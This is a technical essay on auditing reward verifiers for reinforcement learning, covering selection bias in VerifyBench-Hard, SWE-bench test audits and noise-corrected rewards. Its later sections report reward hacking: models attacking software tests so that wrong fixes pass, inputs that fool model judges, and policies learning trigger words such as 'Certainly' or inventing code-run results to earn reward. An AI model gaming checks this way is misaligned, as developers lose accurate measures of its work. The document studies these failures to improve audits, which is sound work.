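Each output's weight is the inverse of its chance of selection, so auditors need to know that chance to compute the weight. Suppose they browse the log and pick out 100 wrong outputs that look tricky. The verifier accepts 14 of these and 2% of the other wrong outputs. The overall false-positive rate is 3.2% if outputs like the 100 make up a tenth of all wrong outputs, 5% if they make up a quarter, and 8% if they make up half. The auditors can't tell which share is right, because "looks tricky" isn't a rule that anyone can apply to the rest of the log to count such outputs.

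Auditors can fix this by first writing down the rule, based on features such as the type of answer or the policy's success rate on the problem, and applying it to every output. They then count the outputs in each group and draw at random from both.

A written rule is still not enough if it gives some outputs no chance of selection. Li (2026) argues in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* that no weighting of the benchmark items a fixed rule kept can represent the ones it removed. A rate averaged over all outputs equals (1 − *W*) × the rate on the kept part + *W* × the rate on the excluded part, where *W* is the excluded share. If auditors leave out a tenth of the wrong outputs and measure a false-positive rate of 5% on the others, the overall rate could be anywhere from 4.5% to 14.5%.

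Published benchmarks commonly leave some of their selection rules undocumented. Li audited ten widely used benchmarks, mostly for search, recommendation and predicting links in databases. Seven excluded at least a fifth of the population they came from, and five had restrictions that their documentation did not fully describe.

### VerifyBench and VerifyBench-Hard

Two test sets for verifiers, released together in May 2025, show how much the choice of cases matters. Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VerifyBench*, built an ordinary set and a hard one from the same pool of reasoning problems. (Li and colleagues' benchmark of university-level questions, described earlier, has the same name but is a separate dataset.)

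The ordinary set, VerifyBench, has 1,000 questions, each with one correct and one wrong output. For VerifyBench-Hard, 18 open models produced about 1.45 million outputs, and five language models judged them. Yan and colleagues kept the outputs on which the judges split three to two and drew 2,000 for annotation. At least two people labelled each output, and another annotator settled disagreements. After the team removed unsuitable cases, 1,000 outputs remained, 291 correct and 709 wrong.

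| Verifier | Helped choose the hard set? | Accuracy, VerifyBench | Accuracy, VerifyBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout | Yes | 90.0% | 48.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Yes | 83.3% | 54.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Yes | 92.4% | 62.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Yes | 94.0% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | Yes | 95.8% | 71.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | No | 94.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-4o | No | 93.2% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No | 95.2% | 86.6% |
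| gpt-oss-120b | No | 95.9% | 87.9% |
| CompassVerifier-32B | No | 92.6% | 87.9% |
| Math-Verify | No | 67.0% | 76.0% |

The paper's text still gives 72.4% as the highest accuracy on the hard set, but its results table includes newer models that reach 87.9%.

The two columns aren't directly comparable, because 50% of outputs are correct in VerifyBench and 29.1% in VerifyBench-Hard. A program that rejected everything would score 50% on VerifyBench and 70.9% on VerifyBench-Hard, where it would beat four of the five judges used to select the hard cases. The change in the mix could also explain why Math-Verify, a rule-based checker, does better on VerifyBench-Hard. With a recall of 45.3% and a false-positive rate of 11.4% on both sets, it would score 67.0% on VerifyBench and 76.0% on VerifyBench-Hard, because a checker that rejects too many outputs does better when most of them are wrong. Auditors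 who want to know how a verifier would behave as a reward need its recall and false-positive rate separately.

They also can't average the two scores to estimate accuracy in ordinary use. For that, they would need to know what share of their own policy's outputs would split the five judges three to two, and they would need a random sample of the remaining outputs. VerifyBench isn't such a sample, because it has equal numbers of correct and wrong outputs, equal numbers of four answer types, and no proofs.

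### Models that choose the test cases

When five judges split three to two on a case, either two or three of them are right, whatever the gold label is. Their average accuracy on cases chosen for such splits must therefore lie between 40% and 60%. The published scores average 60.6%, slightly above that range, so some of the judges' verdicts must have changed between the selection and the final test. The limit does not apply to verifiers outside the panel. Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-120b score almost the same on VerifyBench but differ by 16 points on the hard set, and the selection probably accounts for part of that gap.

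The penalty for panel members arises because an output enters the hard set only when the five judges split three to two. If four of them split two to two, the output enters however the fifth votes, and if the four agree, it stays out. The fifth vote matters only when the others split three to one, and the output then enters only if the fifth judge sides with the minority. With good judges, the majority is usually right, in which case the fifth judge got that output wrong. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which was on the panel, and Qwen3-8B, which was not, both score 94.0% on VerifyBench, but on the hard set Qwen3-30B-A3B scores 5.5 points lower than Qwen3-8B.

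Llama-3.3-70B also helped select the ordinary set. For each question, Yan and colleagues gave the annotators two outputs that the model had judged correct and two that it had judged wrong. Where nearly all the outputs were correct, the ones it had judged wrong would include many it had misjudged, which may help explain its low score of 83.3%.

Li measured the penalty for a related rule, which keeps a question only if few models on a panel can solve it. If the same answers are used to select questions and to score models, a model's own vote can never raise its score on the questions that remain. On a set of programming tasks, a model on a panel of eight scored 4.07 percentage points lower than it did when an outside model took its place on the panel. With 96 models on the panel, the difference was 0.39 points.

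The effect also extended to answers that were not used as votes. Models on a panel of eight lost 1.24 points on their answers to differently worded versions of the tasks. When four of the eight came from the same family, other models from that family scored 0.66 points lower than they did with a more varied panel. A larger panel therefore doesn't fully solve the problem, especially if it includes many related models. These figures come from panels that Li drew at random from stored results, and the size of the penalty could be quite different under a three-to-two rule.

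The problem predates language-model judges of this kind. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used 18 models, one at a time, to remove easy items from language-understanding tests. On one test, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after the strongest model filtered it. Nearly every model fell several places in the ranking when its own base model was used as the filter, and none rose.

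Phang and colleagues also found that the remaining items were the ones on which human annotators had agreed least. They could not tell whether these items were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. Hard cases in an audit may therefore have the least reliable gold labels. If annotators mislabel 10% of the hard outputs in the running example, independently of the verifier, the measured false-positive rate on those outputs is 22.3% instead of 14%. Hard cases need more careful labelling than ordinary ones so that auditors don't count annotators' mistakes as verifier errors.

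Selection by disagreement also misses every error that the whole panel shares. If all five judges accept a wrong output, it never enters VerifyBench-Hard. A search for disagreements would have found none of the 51 items that all nine of Kohli's judges got wrong. The remedy is to add a random sample of the outputs on which the models agreed, as it is when experts relabel only the disagreements. Auditors should also publish the selecting models' names and votes, as Li recommends, and report those models' scores separately.

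### From selected cases to the whole set

An error rate measured on suspicious cases applies only to those cases, but the errors found can still give a minimum rate for the whole set. OpenAI audited the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that o3 had failed to solve consistently and found 82 of them faulty (59.4%), which is 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 tasks. If the other 362 tasks are all faulty too, the overall rate is 88.8% (444 of 500), so the audit alone shows only that the rate is at least 16.4%.

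The true figure is probably much closer to the minimum, because unfair tests make models fail, and the 138 tasks were selected for repeated failure. But this selection method is poor at finding tests that accept wrong fixes. A model can pass such a test consistently, and the task then never comes up for review. The 59.4% is therefore very weak evidence of how often the benchmark's tests produce false positives.

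A modest random sample of the other tasks would narrow the range a lot. If engineers reviewed 60 of the 362 and found no faults, the fault rate among the 362 would very likely be below 5%, which would put the overall rate between 16.4% and about 20%.

Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, used disagreement between models and the answer key to flag 1,140 questions in eight cybersecurity benchmarks. An automated checker with access to web search examined 998 of them. It confirmed 238 (23.8%) as errors in the key, cleared 653 and left 107 unresolved. The researchers state that 23.8% is the precision of their flags, not an estimate of how many answers in the benchmarks are wrong. The benchmarks contain 48,662 questions, so if the checker was right about all 238, at least 0.5% of the answers are wrong. There is no useful maximum, because an error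 in the key raises no flag when the models give the same wrong answer.

### Adversarial cases

An adversarial case is designed to make the verifier fail. It has no natural frequency to weight it by in an error estimate, because a policy might never produce anything like it, or might produce it constantly after enough training. The success rate of attacks also depends on the attacker.

Rajan's 22.4% for 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks came from attacks by Claude Sonnet 4. When the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 attacked the same tests, the rate averaged 57.8% over three runs. When Rajan gave the newer model less information about the reference fix, its average fell to 32.0%. Rajan concludes that the rate "describes the tests and the attacker together" and that auditors should name the attacker and repeat the runs.

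Repeating the runs matters because each one finds somewhat different weaknesses. Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 28, 29 and 28 of the 49 tasks in its three runs, but on 35 different tasks (71.4%) across all three. These figures don't estimate a rate for the whole benchmark, because the tasks were the first 50 in the dataset's order, minus one that did not run properly, and came from only two software projects.

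The success rates of attacks on model judges vary just as widely. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a dedicated search found inputs that fooled judges more than 90% of the time in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. More realistic inputs fooled judges built on Llama models 27.5% to 58% of the time, and judges built on Qwen and Gemma at most 23% of the time. The 90% figure is an upper bound on what a policy might achieve, since a policy may never find such inputs.

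Attack success rates can differ greatly from the error rate on ordinary work. On DeepSWE, another set of software tasks, Rajan's attacks succeeded on 9 of 112 tasks, or 8.0%. Among 1,344 fixes that had passed the same benchmark's tests in ordinary use, a model reviewer judged 12 to be wrong, or 0.9%. The first rate is a share of tasks and the second a share of accepted fixes, but using 8.0% as an estimate of the second would greatly overstate it.

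For the same reason, auditors should keep adversarial cases out of the main table. In the running example, adding 20 successful attacks to the 400 wrong outputs would raise the false-positive rate from 5% to 9.5% (40 out of 420), and adding 40 would raise it to 13.6%. The rate would then depend on how long the auditors kept attacking. They can report separately how many attacks they attempted, which model and what information they used, and how many attacks succeeded.

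A failed attack is only weak evidence that a verifier is sound. Sonnet 4 found no way past the tests on 38 of Rajan's 49 tasks, but the newer model got past the tests on at least 17 of those 38 in every run.

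## How accurate must an audit be to improve training?

How accurate an audit must be depends on how auditors use the result. If they use it to find and remove faulty tasks, some wrong labels do little harm, because a sound task removed by mistake can be replaced. If they use it to choose between verifiers, the estimates only need to be accurate enough to show which verifier is better. Some training algorithms take the verifier's error rates as inputs, so mistakes in those rates affect training directly. Even exact rates can mislead, because two verifiers with the same rates can affect a policy very differently.

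### Choosing between verifiers

The simplest theory treats verifier errors as random, with one fixed chance of accepting any wrong output and another of rejecting any correct one. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) showed in *Rate or Fate?* that, under this assumption, the direction of learning depends only on recall minus the false-positive rate, known as Youden's J. The policy improves if J is positive, learns nothing if it is zero and gets worse if it is negative.

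In the running example, the true gap is 90 − 5 = 85 points. If gold errors are independent of the verifier's, auditors measure 87.2 − 8.8, or about 78 points. The average difference between the training scores of correct and wrong outputs is the gap divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. With 60% of outputs correct, this difference is 0.85 ÷ 0.496 = 1.71, or 84% of what a perfect verifier would give. Using the measured gap instead gives 77%. Auditors would expect slightly slower learning from either figure, so the bias hardly matters here.

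Experiments with random errors mostly found small effects on training. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), a small model averaged 48.4 on six benchmarks after training with clean rewards, 47.8 with 10% false negatives and 46.8 with 10% false positives. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports a best reward of 0.892 when both error rates were 5%, 0.899 when both were 15% and 0.869 when both were 30%. The second paper's figures come from one random seed, but in that experiment, mistaking a 5% error rate for 15% in an audit would have done no harm.

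Longer training does not always make up for verifier errors. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* found that the loss of accuracy from random errors persisted even with much more computation. Gupta and Joshi point out that the prediction of full recovery assumes no penalty for moving away from the starting model, but many training runs include one.

Accuracy is also only a rough guide to how real verifiers perform in training. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which judges that were at most 81% accurate left the policy worse than it started, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. In another study, replacing Math-Verify with a far more accurate verifier raised the trained model's score by only 0.8 points. An audit that can tell a poor verifier from a good one is therefore useful, but small differences in accuracy between good verifiers may not predict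 which will train the better model.

### Training on audited software tasks

Zhang and colleagues tested whether their audit of SWE-Gym improved training. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model on four sets of 512 tasks, with three runs per set. The original and audited sets shared 314 tasks and were about equally hard: before training, the model succeeded in 48.3% of attempts on the original set and 49.8% on the audited set. Only 42 audited tasks had reworded descriptions, so the experiment mainly tested the effect of removing and replacing faulty tasks.

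| Training set | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2% | 53.8% | – |
| Original tasks | 60.2% | 53.5% | 1.4 points |
| Original, without never-solved tasks | 61.3% | 51.4% | 0.9 points |
| Audited tasks | 62.6% | 56.2% | 3.9 points |
| Audited, with tests against false positives | 62.6% | 57.3% | 4.5 points |

Neither benchmark shared a software project with the training tasks. Models trained on the audited set scored 2.4 points higher than models trained on the original set on one benchmark and 2.7 points higher on the other. Averaged over both benchmarks, the three runs on the audited set gained 2.8 to 5.1 points, and the three on the original set gained 0.4 to 2.3. If the audit had no effect, all three audited runs would still beat all three original runs one time in twenty, so the evidence is good but not conclusive.

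The audit improved training even though its human checkers had disputed some of its labels. Nobody has tested how many more wrong labels would have erased the gain, or whether a cheaper audit would have worked as well.

### Why dropping unsolved tasks did not help

Developers often drop tasks that the starting model never solves, assuming that they are too hard. In the original set, 74% of these tasks had tests that rejected correct fixes, compared with 20% of the tasks that the model sometimes solved. Removing them looks like an inexpensive substitute for an audit, but it brought no gain over the original set on average. (One bad run accounts for part of this. Without it, the filtered set's average gain would be 2.3 points, still below the audited set's 3.9.)

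The training algorithm compares attempts at the same task, so it gets no training signal from a group whose attempts all receive the same reward. Faulty tasks that the model never solved made up 11.1% of the groups in training but only 0.9% of the groups with mixed rewards. Faulty tasks that it sometimes solved made up 19.5% of the mixed groups, and the filter kept all of those tasks.

The test for the pandas task required a warning with the exact wording used in the original project. In one group of eight attempts, all eight added a warning. Two matched the wording and earned the reward, while four others failed only because they worded it differently. The policy therefore learned to favour a sentence that the task had never asked for.

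Label accuracy matters most for these sometimes-solved tasks, but the audit was less reliable on them. The human checkers upheld 25 of the 37 flagged assertions they saw from these tasks, compared with all of those they saw from never-solved tasks.

Adding tests against false positives made no detectable difference to held-out scores. The new tests covered 143 of the 512 tasks and caught about a quarter of the false positives in a sample of accepted fixes. Training reward on those 143 tasks fell by about 13 points. When Zhang and colleagues applied the new tests to fixes from runs trained without them, the reward fell by nearly as much, so the policy had barely adapted. The benchmarks' own tests also accept some wrong fixes, so an improvement might not have shown up in the held-out scores.

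### Training on leaky tests

Zhang's MBPP experiment focused on false positives. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 Python exercises for 400 steps, using the original tests for reward in five runs and the extra tests in another five. Training reward was 8.37 points higher with the original tests. On 292 held-out exercises, however, the models trained with the extra tests scored only 0.20 points higher (90% interval −0.42 to 0.74).

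Zhang decided in advance that a gap below 1.5 points would be acceptable, and the result met that standard. But training improved the models by only about 1.6 to 2.9 points, so even a gap of 0.75 points would be a substantial part of that improvement. The extra tests had many faults of their own, so the experiment compared two flawed test suites.

The policy does not seem to have learned to exploit the original tests. The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. The untrained model already made the same kinds of mistakes. On the exercise that produced the most persistent false positives, all 55 confirmed wrong programs differed from one another.

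Even a rough audit could predict where false positives would occur. Before training, Zhang drew 16 programs per exercise from the untrained model and flagged exercises where at least one program passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. During training, 45.9% of the rewarded programs on flagged exercises failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the others. Faulty extra tests would inflate both the number of flagged exercises and the failure rates during training, so the audit partly predicts mistakes in the extra tests. The flags are still a good way to decide which exercises a person should review first.

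### Reconciling the two experiments

Reducing false positives made no detectable difference to held-out scores in either experiment. The gain in the SWE-Gym experiment came from a set with fewer tests that rejected correct work, which the MBPP experiment did not try to remove. The SWE-Gym model was also six times larger and worked on long software tasks, while the MBPP model wrote short functions and improved little under either test suite.

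Neither experiment shows that false positives are harmless in general. According to Zhang and colleagues, *Arctic-SWE* (2026) reports a gain from strengthening the tests on 4,889 tasks whose tests were too loose, although it used single runs. *Arctic-SWE* also shows that a model can learn without any repairs. Training on 3,606 tasks with their original descriptions and tests raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 47.4% to 62.0%.

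### Correcting the training signal

Instead of repairing the verifier, developers can adjust its rewards to allow for its errors. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, use this formula:

corrected reward = (verifier's reward − false-positive rate) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate)

The correction needs both error rates because a single acceptance doesn't establish whether the output was correct. With the true rates in the running example, an accepted output gets a reward of (1 − 0.05) ÷ 0.85 = 1.118 and a rejected one gets −0.05 ÷ 0.85 = −0.059. Correct outputs then average 0.9 × 1.118 − 0.1 × 0.059 = 1, and wrong outputs average 0.

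The biased audit changes the two values to 1.164 and −0.113. Correct outputs now average 1.036 and wrong ones −0.049. Training subtracts the group's average reward, so only the difference between these two averages matters. That difference is now 1.085 (the true gap divided by the measured gap, 85 ÷ 78.3) instead of 1. Every update is therefore 8.5% too large but still points in the right direction.

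This holds for Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation. In ordinary GRPO, that division would cancel the correction entirely, so El Mansouri and colleagues instead divide by an estimate of the true rewards' standard deviation.

The next table applies the same calculation to the earlier audits of this verifier.

| Audit | Measured gap | Size of updates |
|---|---|---|
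| Independent gold errors, 60% of outputs correct | 78.3 points | 8.5% too large |
| Heavily overlapping gold errors, 60% correct | 86.3 points | 1.6% too small |
| Independent gold errors, 20% correct | 69.8 points | 22% too large |
| Independent gold errors, 90% correct | 65.7 points | 29% too large |

A constant error of 8.5% is probably smaller than the uncertainty about the best learning rate. Gold errors matter more if auditors estimate separate rates for easy and hard problems, because the errors would then change how much weight each kind of problem gets in training. The correction is also more sensitive when the verifier is weak. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated a gap of only 23.7 points for one model that scored code, and underestimating that gap by 7 points would make the updates 42% too large.

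In their experiments with real reward models, the correction raised accuracy by 2.3 to 6.7 points on mathematics with Dr. GRPO and by 0.1 to 1.5 points on code. They estimated the error rates partly from correct answers they had deliberately corrupted, and these corrupted answers may differ from a policy's own mistakes. The gains also may not depend on accurate rates. When all problems share one pair of rates, the correction in Dr. GRPO multiplies every reward update by the same constant, so a developer might get the same benefit by tuning the learning rate or the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

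Exact error rates can also fail to improve training. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems, half of which had wrong reference answers. They gave a correction method the true error rates, but it did not consistently beat ordinary training. The method assumes that errors are equally likely on every problem, whereas a wrong reference answer affects the grading of every attempt at that problem only.

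Repairing the references worked better. Zhu and Kang corrected 372 of 600 database-query tasks, and models trained on the corrected set scored 5.7 to 12.1 percentage points higher than those trained on the original.

Zhu and Kang also showed how gold-label errors can distort research on training. Earlier work had found that a model trained only on wrong answers came within 5% of one trained on clean data. They found that at least 16% of those "wrong" answers were correct. When they trained a model without the mislabelled answers, it scored 9 points lower than one trained on clean data.

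### When the policy can learn the error

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random verifier errors with systematic ones, which depend on a feature of the output. They trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a program can check every answer exactly, and added one kind of error at a time to the verifier. These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B.

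| Error added to the verifier | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| None | 85.6% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right value | 69.2% |
| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3% |
| Accepts any output containing "python" | 0.6% |

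The policy could avoid the rejected format and still answer correctly, so that error did little damage. The word "Certainly" fitted easily into a normal solution, and once the policy always used it, every output earned the reward and learning stalled. With "python", the policy began to write code and invent the result of running it. (Random errors were not always harmless. Rejecting half of the correct answers lowered another model's accuracy from 93.5% to 80.0%.)

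Egashira and colleagues attribute the differences to how often the feature appears before training and whether outputs containing it are more or less accurate than other answers to the same problem. Outputs containing "reason step by" or "let me verify" were less accurate than average by similar amounts. But "reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of outputs, and rewarding it reduced accuracy to 2%, while "let me verify" appeared in 5.9%, and the policy rewarded for it still reached 89%.

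The initial error rate can even rank verifiers in the wrong order. Egashira and colleagues tested a verifier that accepted wrong answers slightly above or below the correct value. When they restricted the error to one side, the initial false-positive rate fell, but the trained models were worse. The one-sided error probably taught the policy to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

### Recording what triggers each error

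An audit should therefore record which feature of an output caused the verifier's mistake, if auditors can identify one. Suppose 25 of the 1,000 outputs in the running example contain a phrase that makes the verifier accept anything, and that 5 of them are correct and 20 wrong. If those 20 are the verifier's only false positives, the false-positive rate is 5%, the same as if they had nothing in common. But because they share the phrase, the policy can earn more reward by using it.

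Auditors can test a suspected trigger by adding it to wrong outputs that the verifier rejected and running the verifier again. They need no new gold labels if the addition cannot make the outputs correct. They should then count how often the policy produces the trigger, and repeat the count as training changes the policy. They should also compare the accuracy of outputs with and without the trigger on each problem. One model in the study by Egashira and colleagues never wrote "python" during training, so the verifier error triggered by that word had no effect on it.

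The comparison depends on a few gold labels being right. In the example, only 20% of the outputs with the phrase are correct, compared with 60% overall, which is a strong warning. If the phrase also misled the annotators into accepting the 20 wrong outputs, all 25 would be labelled correct and the phrase would look like a sign of good work. This would take errors in only 2% of the gold labels, so auditors should have an independent expert check every output that contains a suspected trigger.
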